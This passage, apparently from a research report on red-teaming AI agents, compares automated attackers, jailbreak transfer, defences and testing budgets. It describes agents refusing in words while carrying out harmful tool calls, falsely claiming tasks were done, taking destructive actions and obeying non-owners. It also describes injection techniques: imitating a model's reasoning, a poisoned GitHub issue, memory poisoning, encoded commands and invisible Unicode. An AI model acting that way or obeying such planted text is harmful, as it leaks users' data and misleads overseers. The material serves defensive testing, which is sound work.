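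GPT-Red produced at least one attack that OpenAI considered new when it appeared. The planted text imitates the target's own reasoning, so the target treats the attacker's instruction as a conclusion it has already reached. Attacks like this emerged late in training, after simpler ones had stopped working. So an attacker that learns from its successes can still find a new technique if its targets keep improving. But Wallace and colleagues warn that human testers may find classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't find.

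Example attacks and general guidance strongly affect what GPT-Red writes. A tester could use examples to steer it towards a neglected technique, but giving it only familiar examples might limit it to familiar attacks.

Developers can also reward variety directly, but an attacker model may earn the reward through superficial changes. Damianakis and Psounis note that if the reward depends on differences between words or embeddings, attackers can raise their scores by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. According to their account of Google DeepMind's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, Google rewards its automated red-teamer for fundamentally different ways of manipulating the model, but not for new wordings. Google hasn't published its list of strategies or any coverage figures, so outsiders can't judge how well this works.

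In one case from the same report, a narrower attack did better. As Damianakis and Psounis relay it, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts. When Google restricted the attacker to turn injection, a form of structural spoofing, the model resisted in only 36%. The general attacker could also use turn injection, so it evidently hadn't explored that technique thoroughly. Spreading a limited number of attempts across many techniques can leave too few for the one that works.

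This gives testers a reason to give each class of attack its own budget. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which an agent resists the best attacker limited to class c. If a tester tries only a set of classes S out of all classes C, then

min R_c over S ≥ min R_c over C

In other words, leaving out a class can make the agent's weakest point look stronger than it is, but never weaker.

### Counting different weaknesses

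A search can also keep planting text in the same few places or trying to make the agent do the same few things. *ASPIRE* accounts for this by defining a vulnerability as a combination of a harmful consequence, an injection method and the text's location. In the phishing example, moving the same trick from Bob's article to the title of a Slack channel would count as a new vulnerability if it worked.

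ASPIRE uses two language-model "experts". One explores untested combinations, and the other works on promising ones, for example by checking whether a successful method also works in another place. On AgentDojo environments, with Gemini 3.7 Flash as both attacker and target, the explorer alone succeeded in 40.0% of its tests and found 81 distinct vulnerabilities. The other expert alone succeeded in 45.5% but found only 24. Together, they succeeded in 52.4% and found 96. Each expert can propose up to eight tests per round, so some of the gain from using both may come from running more tests.

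These percentages aren't comparable with AutoPI's success rates on fixed AgentDojo scenarios, because they are shares of tests that ASPIRE designed, including the user's request and the harmful consequence.

ASPIRE also reuses experience without storing attack texts. It saves lessons about the search, such as when to try another place for the planted text or give up on an exhausted approach. Across four attacker models, this memory raised the attack success rate on AgentDojo by an average of 6.9 percentage points. The published comparison doesn't show whether the memory also increased the number of different vulnerabilities found.

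To see whether successes were spread evenly, the researchers used normalised entropy. If p_k is the share of successful attacks in category k, and there are K categories, then

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k ÷ ln K

The result is 1 if the successes are spread evenly across the categories and 0 if all fall into one. All four attacker models scored between 0.76 and 0.80 for injection methods. For harmful consequences, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.90, but the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.59. The smaller model's methods were about as varied, but its successes were concentrated in a few kinds of harm, which counting techniques alone would not show.

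The choice of measure can also change which defence looks best. PIGuard reduced ASPIRE's success rate the most, from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON reduced it only to 51.0%. But Damianakis and Psounis report that MELON removed 18.8% of the distinct vulnerabilities, compared with 12.5% for PIGuard.

### What models learn from a narrow set of attacks

Developers train models on the attacks red-teamers find, so a narrow search might produce models that resist only a narrow range of attacks. To look for this effect, He et al. trained Qwen3-4B to resist a mixture of fixed attacks and attacks from a reinforcement-learning attacker, which had concentrated on two templates.

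After training, the success rate of one family of attacks that the model hadn't seen rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. On average, though, the success rate of unseen static attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and that of an automated search fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. The model also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 49.5% compared with 61.9% before training.

The rise for the one family is weaker evidence than it may seem, amounting to about 21 more successes in 420 cases. If the two sets of results were independent, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time. He and colleagues tested the same cases before and after training, so comparing the results case by case could give a clearer answer. The comparison is also between a trained and an untrained model. To attribute the rise to the two templates, the researchers would need to compare the trained model with one trained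 on the same number of more varied attacks.

In another experiment, which comes closer to that comparison, He and colleagues ran their attacker with and without a reward for variety and trained a new defender on the attacks from each stage. Without the reward, the success rate of an unseen attack rose from 20% at the first stage to 25% at the last. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%. The reward seems to have helped, but the run with the reward started from a much worse defender, and the two runs ended only five percentage points apart.

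What the model learns to check may matter as much as the variety of attacks. When He and colleagues also trained the model to reason about whether its next action followed from the user's request, the average success rate of unseen static attacks fell from 19.6% to 4.2%. A model trained this way may be able to reject an unfamiliar injection because the action doesn't follow from the request, whatever the injected text looks like. Even with this training, the automated search succeeded 27.5% of the time.

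Similar gaps have appeared in larger models. Damianakis and Psounis cite Anthropic's finding that training a model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions in text that a user pastes. The training had focused on one route by which injections enter the model's context.

OpenAI's results suggest that training a model on a wide range of attacks can help it resist new ones. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks but held out some strong attacks, whole datasets and all of agentic coding for testing. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out set, and as many as 89% in one. Wallace and colleagues don't compare it with a model trained on a narrower range of attacks, so the results don't show how much the variety helped.

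### Are new attacks made from old skills?

Starting from past attacks may be less limiting than these experiments suggest if most new attacks reuse familiar ideas. Dabas and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026) that new jailbreaks mostly do. According to He and colleagues' summary of the paper, later jailbreaks often reuse and recombine strategies from earlier ones. Damianakis and Psounis report that the paper also found models resist unseen jailbreaks better when a training set of the same size covers more of these underlying strategies.

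Other evidence supports this. Nasr and colleagues' search found attacks that worked against agents, but they noticed no completely new strategy. GPT-Red got an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to change prices by forging details that made a message seem to come from an administrator. Pretending to be someone in authority is an old trick, but it worked on a system that GPT-Red had previously attacked only in simulation.

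This is a reason to reuse techniques rather than replay texts, since an idea such as imitating a trusted source applies to many scenarios. But reusing old techniques helps only if testers keep trying the less successful ones and combine them in new ways. The finding about training also implies that a library should cover many skills, because ten versions of one trick may teach a model little more than one version.

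A tester could cover every technique in a catalogue and still miss a combination that works. AutoPI's sweep specifies one type of technique at a time, but attack templates in existing collections use a median of three techniques. AutoPI's 132 types form 8,646 pairs and 374,660 groups of three, far too many to try in every scenario.

Whether an attack counts as new also depends on how broadly skills are defined. GPT-Red's imitation of a model's reasoning could count as a new skill, or as another way to make text appear to come from a trusted source. If skills are defined broadly enough, almost any attack is a recombination of old ones. But a tester might have "imitate a trusted source" in a library for years without thinking to imitate the model's own reasoning.

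*Adversarial Déjà Vu* is also about jailbreaks, where the attacker mostly controls the words of a conversation. Attacks on agents can differ in where the text sits, when the agent reads it and which tools the agent can use afterwards. In one of ASPIRE's successful attacks, text planted in the title of an otherwise empty Slack channel led the agent to invite outsiders into the workspace. A catalogue of ways to phrase an attack wouldn't have led a tester to try a channel title.

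## Do chatbot jailbreaks point testers at the wrong agent failures?

Chatbot jailbreaks still work on agents, and agents often carry out requests that the same model refuses in a chat, so testers have good reason to keep using these jailbreaks. But jailbreaks only test whether the model agrees when a user asks for something forbidden. Agents can also do harm through ordinary actions, when they obey someone who had no right to instruct them or make a mistake when nobody is attacking.

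### Evidence that jailbreaks carry over

In October 2024, two teams published tests of whether the refusals that models learn for chat also protect agents. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau et al., 2024) introduced BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for browser agents. Each task has a matching chat request that differs from it as little as possible. For example, the chatbot has to write an email that persuades someone to share their social security number, while the agent has to write the email to a particular address. For 77 of the tasks, the team made imitation websites so that the agent couldn't post anything on the real ones.

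Without a jailbreak, GPT-4o complied with 12 of the 100 requests as a chatbot and attempted 74 as a browser agent. The GPT-4 Turbo agent attempted 67, and the agents running on the six other models attempted between 10 and 25. The length of the agent's prompt doesn't seem to explain the gap between chatbot and agent. When the researchers put about 25,000 tokens of web page content in front of the chat requests, every model complied with fewer than 10.

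Kumar and colleagues then tried jailbreak methods designed for chatbots. Together, they got the GPT-4o agent to attempt all 100 tasks and the o1 agent to attempt 68. These totals combine several methods, so they overstate what a single jailbreak would achieve. They also include tasks the agents attempted but didn't finish.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests whether jailbroken agents can complete malicious tasks. It has 110 tasks, each requiring two to eight tools. In one, the agent must find a seller of fake passports and email an order. Versions that give less detail or a hint about the first tool bring the total to 440. Each correct step gets partial credit, so a jailbreak that leaves the model too incoherent to act scores low.

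Many models complied with a large number of these tasks without any jailbreak. A jailbreak template written for chatbots needed only minor changes to work on agents, and the jailbroken agents could still carry out several steps in order.

Tests from 2025 support the same conclusion. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), Chiang and colleagues found that a web agent failed to refuse 46.6% of a set of malicious tasks, although the same model refused all of them without a browser. The survey also cites Saha and colleagues, who found that jailbreaks meant to produce malicious code succeeded 1.6 times as often, on average, when the model worked inside a coding agent.

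The models in those tests are now old. In September 2026, Mia and colleagues published a test of nine established jailbreaks on an agent that used Qwen3.5-4B to choose tools and Llama-3.1-8B to write its replies. With no added defence, the jailbreaks succeeded 34% of the time on average. Harmful requests from another dataset, sent without a jailbreak, succeeded 2.5% of the time.

Success rates varied widely between jailbreaks. AutoDAN, which evolves a prompt through repeated selection, succeeded on 76% of the requests, while GCG, which searches for a string of characters that breaks safety training, never succeeded. Some defences were just as uneven. ICD, for example, stopped three of the jailbreaks completely but let AutoDAN through 66% of the time. A tester who replayed only one or two old jailbreaks could easily have missed the agent's weakness.

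Mia and colleagues used small models, one of them from 2024, so their results don't show how well the same jailbreaks work on the strongest current agents. They also didn't run the jailbreaks on the models alone, which would have shown whether the agent was easier to jailbreak than a chatbot. Even so, tests across the three years consistently show that a refusal in chat is weak evidence that an agent will refuse.

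### Permitted actions for the wrong person

Testers use jailbreaks to check whether a model will do something it should refuse to do for anyone. That check doesn't fit the phishing example, where sending the link is a failure only because a stranger requested it through Bob's article.

To recognise such a failure, a tester has to know who gave the instruction and what that person was entitled to ask for. The result also depends on where the agent finds the text, which accounts and files it can reach, what it keeps in memory and what else it has read. Jailbreak collections usually include none of this information, so testers who replay the prompts on an agent mostly learn whether the model will agree to forbidden requests.

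Benchmarks of harmful agent tasks close part of this gap. In 53 of BrowserART's tasks, the harm comes from a series of actions that may each look innocent, as when an agent keeps guessing the password to someone's account. But the malicious instructions still come from the user, as they do by design in AgentHarm. Andriushchenko and colleagues contrast AgentHarm with AgentDojo, where the user is harmless. They also argue that testers can't simply reuse jailbreak benchmarks for agents, because realistic tasks with several steps differ too much from questions and answers.

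Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond Jailbreaks* (2026) describes two tests of a financial assistant agent that the company built for research. In one, which used a standard attack library, the agent received a risk score of 11 out of 100. None of the content safety attacks worked, but about 20% of the prompt injections and all of the attempts to extract the system prompt did.

For the second test, a program questioned the agent to find out which tools it had, what was in its database and which words its filter blocked. Another program then used this information to write attacks. This time the risk score was 71. The attacks got the agent to reveal other customers' transaction histories and to move $440,000 across 88 digital wallets.

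The attack on the wallets presented the request as role-play for a film, a familiar jailbreak technique. It worked on the fifth attempt because it told the agent to use its database and withdrawal tools and to ignore errors about balances. The standard library had no attack that mentioned those tools. In this case the old technique was still useful, but the library's attacks applied it to the wrong goals.

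Palo Alto Networks devised the risk score and sells the product that ran these tests, so the figures are partly advertising. The second test also adapted its attacks over repeated attempts, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 11 to 71 came from knowing the agent's tools.

### When the reply and the action disagree

Testers often judge a jailbreak by reading the model's reply, but an agent can refuse in its reply after it has already done what the attacker wanted.

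Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models and found that each sometimes refused a harmful request in words while carrying it out through tool calls. Even when the system prompt reinforced the safety rules, 219 such cases remained. Enforcing rules while the agent ran reduced information leaks in every model, but it had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden tool calls.

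*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compares models' chat refusals with their tool calls over 2,304 prompts. A model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted how safe its tool calls were. In the worst case, a model made unsafe tool calls for 66% of the requests it had refused in chat.

The same work looked for a cause inside the models. The internal signal that accompanies a refusal in chat was weaker in four of the five models when they chose an action, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe tool call. But restoring the signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the models, so something else about having tools seems to contribute.

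The order of events can also mislead a tester. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), models sometimes called a search tool before refusing the request in words, so a tester who read only the final answer would record a refusal. That may not matter much for a search, but if an agent makes a payment or sends a message before refusing, the refusal comes too late to prevent the action.

Training on written refusals doesn't reliably fix the problem. *Before Retrieval Begins* describes a small trial in which researchers trained models on 80 harmful requests paired with refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with normal answers. Some models became less likely to call the tool for harmful requests and otherwise behaved as before. But Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling it for harmless requests too.

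Mia and colleagues used chat requests from AgentHarm to examine the steps between the request and the reply. Their attacks included TRACE, which breaks a harmful goal into smaller tasks, and MINJA, which plants text in the agent's memory. The table shows the results with and without Self-Eval, the defence that was best at preventing harmful replies.

| Condition | Harmful final replies | Unsafe steps before the reply |
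|---|---|---|
| No attack | 13.5% | 26.0% of plans |
| TRACE | 11.5% | 91.5% of plans |
| TRACE with Self-Eval | 0% | 93.6% of plans |
| MINJA | 17.3% | 93.2% of memory entries |
| MINJA with Self-Eval | 0% | 95.7% of memory entries |

Nearly all the plans were unsafe with both TRACE and Self-Eval, and the planted memories remained available for later conversations. A tester who read only the replies would have concluded instead that TRACE had no effect and that Self-Eval had solved the problem.

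These figures don't measure harm directly. A language model judged the steps, and an unsafe plan does no damage unless the agent acts on it. The sample was also small, apparently about 52 requests judging by the percentages, so the difference between 13.5% and 11.5% is probably a single reply.

Replies can also make an attack look more successful than it was, because an agent may claim to have done something it hasn't. Palo Alto Networks checked its logs for this reason before concluding that the agent had changed the wallet balances. AgentDojo avoids both errors by checking the environment.

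### Attacks on deployed products

Chang and colleagues classified six publicly documented attacks on real systems, which show how these differences matter outside benchmarks. They chose the cases for variety, so the cases show what can happen but not how common each kind of attack is. In three of the six, the agent's permissions, memory or reading order mattered more than any unusual wording.

**The GitHub leak.** An attacker posts an issue (a bug report or request) in a public GitHub repository. It looks genuine, so the user asks an agent to deal with it. The agent is connected to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving models tools. While working on the issue, the agent follows the attacker's instruction to collect information from the user's private repositories. It then publishes that information in a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public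 repository.

Reading repositories and opening pull requests are normal work for a coding agent. The attack depends on the agent having access to private and public repositories at the same time, so the same text would leak nothing from an agent that could read only public ones. According to Damianakis and Psounis, practitioners work on the assumption that no model behaviour can make an agent safe once it can access private data, read untrusted content and send information out. A tester could look for that combination before writing any attack text.

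In one attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot's memory, a user asks Copilot to summarise what seems to be an ordinary document about Albert Einstein. Copilot writes the summary and asks whether it was helpful. If the user answers either way, Copilot saves the attacker's instruction to its memory. The instruction persists across conversations and later affects replies that contain the user's secrets.

A test that stopped at the summary would find nothing wrong. To catch this attack, a tester would have to answer Copilot's question, inspect its memory and then start another conversation. Chang and colleagues point out that the agent may later treat a stored rule as trusted guidance, even though it came from an untrusted source.

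One attack on Devin, a coding agent that can research problems on the web, uses two malicious pages. The first gets Devin to start a web server that makes Devin's files available on its own machine, then sends it to the second page. That page gets Devin to open the server to the internet and leak the address.

The attack needs both pages because the first leads the agent to start a local file server and the second leads it to expose the files to the internet. A tester who tried each page separately could therefore record two failed attacks. The first page may also look harmless, since starting a local server is routine in software development.

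Recording every tool call wouldn't be enough to catch another of the six attacks. In that attack, a user asks a command-line assistant about one customer in a spreadsheet. Planted text in a cell makes the model encode information from other rows into an escape sequence, a string of characters that a terminal program treats as a command. When the model prints the sequence, the macOS Terminal looks up an internet address that contains the stolen data. Because the terminal sends the data and the model only writes a reply, a tester would have to monitor network traffic to notice the leak.

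### Where old tricks still mattered

Two of the six cases support the use of attack libraries. In October 2024, researchers attacked Claude's computer-use feature with a PDF of setup instructions that the user had asked Claude to follow. Claude refused to run a destructive command written in plain text, but it decoded and ran the command when the researchers disguised it with Base64 and ROT13, two standard ways of encoding text. A library that included encoded commands could have led a tester to this weakness, which someone who tried only the plain command would have missed.

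The other case used invisible text. Claude can load packages of instructions called Skills. The attacker took a legitimate security Skill from a collection curated by OpenAI and added an instruction for Claude to run a command on the user's computer. The instruction was written in Unicode characters that Claude can read but people can't see. A collection of hidden-text tricks would have helped here too, but a tester would also have needed to think of putting the text in a Skill, which the user already trusted.

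Damianakis and Psounis looked at a larger set of thirteen incidents that became public between 2024 and 2026. They found that each attack used at most three of PIAtlas's six classes of construction.

| Class | Incidents that used it |
|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 13 |
| Structural spoofing | 5 |
| Social engineering | 2 |
| Scenario framing | 2 |
| Output coercion | 2 |
| Obfuscation | 1 |

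Counting documented variants of the attacks would add one incident to each of two categories, structural spoofing and obfuscation. In GitHub Copilot, a plain instruction in a code comment let an attacker run commands on the user's machine, and a later variant made the instruction invisible. An attack that stole data through Slack's AI assistant combined a simple instruction with a fake error message.

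Attacks often succeeded because of how they were delivered. Some attackers hid text in parts of a web page that people don't see. Others got the agent to include an image whose address contained the stolen data, so loading the image sent the data out.

Few of the disclosed attacks used obfuscation, while most of the sampled templates in the LLMail-Inject contest did. Many of the disclosed attacks may not have faced a filter like the ones in that contest, and researchers who publish an attack have little reason to make it more complicated than necessary. The incidents therefore don't show that testers can drop obfuscation, and Damianakis and Psounis warn against reading them that way. They also note that the set is small and contains mostly systems with tools.

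Together, the incidents suggest that testers can find many agent failures with known techniques if they deliver them through new routes. The GitHub attacker didn't need unusual phrasing, but to find the same failure, a tester would have had to build a scenario in which one agent could reach both private and public repositories. Jailbreak collections include very few scenarios of this kind, though they offer plenty of phrasing.

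### Forty AgentDojo cases, rewritten

Chang and colleagues also ran an experiment to see whether a different kind of case could expose weaknesses that existing ones miss. They took all 40 user tasks from AgentDojo's office workspace and gave each a randomly chosen attacker's goal. GPT-5.6-Terra then rewrote each case so that the attack had three properties:

- It applied only under a stated condition.
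- It concerned the same topic as the user's task.
- It changed the content of something the agent was already going to produce, without adding or removing any actions.

In the phishing example, an attack of this kind might take effect only if the user asks for a summary, and then put the link inside it. The agent would still send Alice one message, as the user expected.

The team tested GPT-5.6-Luna on the original and rewritten cases with no added defence, then with each of four defences. They also tested Meta SecAlign-70B in place of Luna. No attack succeeded on the 40 original cases in any of the six setups. The table shows the results for the rewritten cases. Chang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the last column contains exact binomial intervals calculated from their results.

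| Setup | How it works | Successful attacks | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | Luna alone | 7 of 40 | 17.5% | 7–33% |
| CaMeL | Plans actions separately from reading untrusted data, and restricts tool calls | 1 of 40 | 2.5% | 0–13% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent with a different user task and compares its tool calls | 8 of 40 | 20.0% | 9–36% |
| DeBERTa | Scans text with a small classifier | 3 of 40 | 7.5% | 2–20% |
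| PromptArmor | Uses a language model to find and remove injections | 3 of 40 | 7.5% | 2–20% |
| Meta SecAlign-70B | Replaces Luna with a model trained to resist injections | 7 of 40 | 17.5% | 7–33% |

For the original cases, the interval runs from 0% to 9%, so an agent with a perfect score on 40 cases could still have a real weakness. This interval also overlaps slightly with the one for the rewritten cases. But each rewritten case has a matching original, and comparing the pairs is a more sensitive test. The results differed in seven pairs, and in all seven only the rewritten attack worked. If the two versions were equally likely to succeed, all seven differences would be in the same direction only 1.6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁷).

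That calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, because Chang and colleagues chose Luna partly for its perfect score on the originals. However, two other models also did worse on the rewritten cases. Without a defence, successful attacks rose from 0 to 18 of 40 on GPT-4o mini and from 2 to 10 on Llama 3.3 70B.

Forty cases are too few to rank the defences reliably. Eight attacks succeeded against MELON and seven against the undefended model, which is practically the same result. Only one succeeded against CaMeL, but even that difference from the undefended model could be due to chance.

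MELON didn't help, perhaps because an attack that applies only to the user's original task does nothing in MELON's second run and so leaves no matching call to find.

The defences also differed in how much they interfered with ordinary work. On the rewritten cases, the agent completed the user's task 90% of the time with PromptArmor and 40% with DeBERTa. CaMeL had a low attack rate, but the agent completed the task only 27.5% of the time with it.

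A more basic limitation of the experiment is that the rewriting could change more than the three properties. GPT-5.6-Terra was allowed to make small changes to the user's task, and the attacker's goal and the test for success could change too. In one published example of this kind of rewriting, the original goal was to email all the user's files to a stranger. The new goal was to add a sentence containing the stranger's email address to the agent's reply. A model might agree to the second simply because it seems less harmful.

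Chang and colleagues therefore describe the change in success rates as a difference between two sets of cases and don't attribute it to the three properties. To find out which property matters, they would need to change one at a time while keeping the user's task and the attacker's goal fixed. The experiment still shows that a tester who relied on the original cases would have given all six setups a perfect score and missed some attacks written in ordinary language.

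### Failures without an attacker

An agent can also do damage without being attacked. It might delete files while tidying a folder, or go further than the user asked because the extra step seemed helpful. Attack libraries can't test for this directly because there is no attack text to replay.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents in a working laboratory environment. The agents had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, file storage, lasting memory and the ability to run commands. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents, sometimes making ordinary requests and sometimes attacking them. The paper describes eleven cases in detail.

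The agents took destructive actions on the systems they ran on, used resources without limit and disclosed sensitive information. They also obeyed people who weren't their owners, which doesn't necessarily require a jailbreak. If an agent doesn't check whether a person has the right to instruct it, a polite request may be enough. In other cases, unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, which a test of a single agent couldn't reveal.

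In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed that it had not. A tester who trusted the reply would have missed this failure, just as they would have missed the actions of agents that acted first and then refused in words. However, the request behind a false report of success may have been harmless.

*Agents of Chaos* is an exploratory study, so it shows that these failures can happen in realistic conditions but not how often they do. Its list also mixes failures under attack with failures during ordinary use. To measure the second kind, a team would have to run many ordinary tasks without an attacker and count the harmful side effects.

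Andriushchenko and colleagues describe ToolEmu, a 2023 benchmark, as a test for accidental harm that assumes a well-meaning user. A language model imitates the tools, so testers can try dangerous situations without connecting the agent to real systems. The model also grades the results, so its errors can affect both the simulation and the grade.

A tester could adapt the phishing scenario in the same way by removing the planted text and keeping the user's request. The agent should read Bob's article and send Alice a summary. The tester would then check whether the agent did anything else, such as delete a message, add a recipient or open a file it had no reason to use. A program that checks only whether Alice received the phishing link would miss these actions.

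## How can a team divide its effort between old and new attacks?

A team with a limited testing budget has to divide it between rerunning attacks that once worked and looking for failures that its stored tests miss. Reruns are easier to budget for. Suppose the team can run its agent 10,000 times before a release. Replaying 40 stored tests 100 times each would use 4,000 runs and leave 6,000 for exploration. If the collection grew to 100 tests, replays would use all 10,000. The team therefore has to decide which findings to turn into stored tests, how often to run each test and when to drop it.

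### Turning a finding into a test

Suppose the notice in Bob's article makes the agent send Alice the phishing link. The tester first saves everything needed to repeat the run, including the model version and settings, the system prompt, the tools, the state of the Slack workspace, and the exact position of the planted text.

The tester should then read the transcript to confirm that the agent did something wrong. *From Red-Team Finding to Regression Test*, a tutorial from the testing software company Giskard, advises developers to read each failure like a bug report, because the model acting as judge may be mistaken. In its example, a customer asked a shop's support bot for beauty products for women with blonde hair and fair skin. The bot suggested some, and the judge recorded a failure for stereotyping.

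Next, the tester looks for the smallest case that still reproduces the attack. They remove one thing at a time, such as a channel, a tool or a sentence of the notice, and replay the attack after each removal. If the attack still works, the removed part wasn't necessary. The result might be a workspace with one channel, one article, a tool for reading the page and a tool for sending a message.

Random variation makes it harder to cut an attack down to the parts it needs than to do the same with an ordinary software bug. If the attack works 60% of the time, a single replay will fail 40% of the time even when the removed part was irrelevant. Six replays in a row would all fail only 0.4% of the time. The tester should also keep the full original case, because an agent may behave differently in a nearly empty workspace.

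A program should then check the environment for the link and for the summary the user asked for, as in AgentDojo. In Giskard's tutorial, a bot with stricter instructions refused a customer's whole request and still passed, because the test checked only that the reply was fairly long and lacked the attacker's phrase.

Near misses are worth recording separately. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests at Google DeepMind that counted an attack as successful only if Gemini called the right function with the user's private data in it. Gemini often called the function but sent the word "PLACEHOLDER" instead of the data. Those runs leaked nothing, but Gemini had still followed the attacker's instruction to call the function.

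### Varying one thing at a time

A stored test that uses only an attack's original text can't show whether a fix also blocks variants of that attack. The tester can find out by running variants that each differ from the original in one respect.

| What changes | Variant of the phishing test | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A paraphrase of the notice in the same article | The fix blocks particular phrases |
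| Delivery | The same notice in a channel title | The agent is wary of web pages but not of other sources |
| Goal | The notice asks the agent to invite a stranger to the workspace | The agent rejects suspicious links but still obeys the notice |
| Tools | The agent can send email as well as Slack messages | The fix covers only one way of sending the link |
| Timing | The notice applies only when the user next writes to Alice | The agent stops checking once it has finished the first task |

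Chang and colleagues built variants like these from a single AgentDojo case. One split the attacker's instruction into two parts, another encoded it, and a third turned it into a rule for the agent to remember. If only one variant works, the tester knows where to look for the cause. Some weaknesses will appear only when two changes occur together, so a few variants should combine changes.

Someone outside the group that fixes the agent should keep some variants hidden from that group. Rewording alone may not make a hidden variant different enough. Shi and colleagues separated their training and test sets by tool as well as by conversation, so Gemini 2.5 trained on attacks that used an email function but not on any that used the calendar function.

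An automated search called TAP succeeded 99.8% of the time with the email function on Gemini 2.0, but only 53.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5. With the unfamiliar calendar function, its success rate fell only from 100% to 94.6%. A team that tested only email would have greatly overestimated the improvement against TAP. Another search, Actor-Critic, became about 38% less successful with each function, so the training did carry over to the unfamiliar tool. The comparison includes only one tool of each kind, so it can't show how much of the difference came from training.

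Once developers have seen a hidden variant, it belongs with the ordinary tests, and the team needs a new one to replace it.

### How often to run a test, and when to retire it

The number of replays depends on how rare a success the team is willing to miss. A team might run 25 replays after each change to the agent. It might run 300, which brings the upper bound on the success rate down to about 1%, only for releases or for attacks where one success would be very harmful.

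Giskard recommends a similar schedule with three stages. Developers run a few tests with fixed text every time they save a code change. After a fix, they replay the collection of tests in which the problem appeared. Every night or week, they generate new attacks. When developers replay tests after a fix, a model often rewrites the attack each time, which can expose a fix that blocks only the old wording. However, a different result may then come from the new wording rather than the fix.

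A team can retire a test when the agent no longer has the tool or data source that the attack needs. If the agent has passed a test for a long time, running it less often is safer than deleting it, since old weaknesses can return. If developers have trained the model on the test's text, the team should add a variant with different wording or delivery.

A long series of passes can also mean that the test has broken. Someone may have renamed a channel, for example, so the agent never opens Bob's article. The team can check by running the test on an old version of the agent that it knows to be vulnerable. Even in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, CAISI had to fix various bugs in the standard scenarios before using them.

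### Choosing what to explore next

To find what its stored tests miss, a team can start from the agent's design and list where the agent reads text, what actions it can take, what permissions allow each action, and what it stores between tasks. The table lists these for an invented version of the Slack agent that can also save notes to memory.

| Where the attacker's text appears | Send a message | Invite an outsider | Save a rule to memory |
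|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Tested | No test | No test |
| Channel message | Tested | No test | No test |
| Channel title | No test | No test | No test |
| Saved note | No test | No test | No test |

Ten of the twelve combinations have no test. The team may be able to rule out some of them because the agent's design makes them impossible. Chang and colleagues' taxonomy, for example, rules out planting a lasting rule in an agent that keeps nothing between tasks. For the remaining combinations, the team could ask who can write to each source and how much damage the action could do. Anyone can publish a web page, but usually only a workspace member can rename a channel. Inviting an outsider could expose every later conversation, so a web page that tells the agent to send an invitation would be a sensible place to start.

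The tester waits until then to search the attack library for techniques that suit this combination. The notice written in the user's name might work with a new goal. If it fails, the tester can try other techniques before moving on.

A tester who starts from the library is likely to work in the opposite order. That tester could put all 132 types of wording in AutoPI's catalogue into Bob's article and still have tested only one combination in the table. But the library is ready to use, while each new combination may need its own environment and scoring program. If the team has only an afternoon, replaying a library may be the better choice.

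The map can also be wrong, because it contains only the routes the team knows about. A list of tools wouldn't have included the macOS Terminal, which leaked a spreadsheet's contents by looking up an internet address. Accounts of past incidents can supply new rows and columns for the table, as well as wordings to try.

CAISI worked partly in this way. It added attacker goals for security risks that AgentDojo didn't cover: running a program from an untrusted address, stealing large amounts of data, and sending personalised phishing emails. The agent frequently complied in all three areas. Trying only new wordings for AgentDojo's existing goals would not have tested these actions.

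### When is exploration running dry?

The number of successful attacks is a poor guide to whether a team should keep looking for new attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports an experiment in which the automated attacker PISmith produced 7,132 successful attacks on a small model and another, RL-Hammer, produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks. The most successful of these succeeded in 19 of 40 cases against the copy trained on the larger collection and 11 of 40 against the other.

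With only 40 cases, that difference could be due to chance, although the larger collection also produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups the researchers tested. They attribute at least part of the gap to attackers reusing the same tricks. By their measure, both collections added little new coverage after the early part of training.

A team can look for this kind of repetition by sorting its successes into kinds and counting the kinds that have appeared only once. If most kinds have turned up many times, new ones are probably becoming rare. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published and credited to Alan Turing, puts a number on this. If n is the number of successes and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, then

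P(the next success is of an unseen kind) ≈ f₁ ÷ n

If a campaign had 100 successes and 5 kinds appeared only once each, the estimate would be 5 ÷ 100 = 5%. Any of those 5 successes would have been a new discovery if it had come last, because the other 99 don't include its kind, while any of the remaining 95 would have repeated a kind already found.

To decide whether more testing is worthwhile, the team should divide by the number of attempts instead of the number of successes. If the 100 successes took 2,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt will reveal a new kind is about 5 ÷ 2,000 = 0.25%, so the team should expect to need roughly 400 more attempts to find one.

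### How software testers use the estimate

Ecologists had long used the estimate to judge how many species a survey had missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing, which means running software on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. Böhme treats each input as an animal and the path it takes through the software's code as its species.

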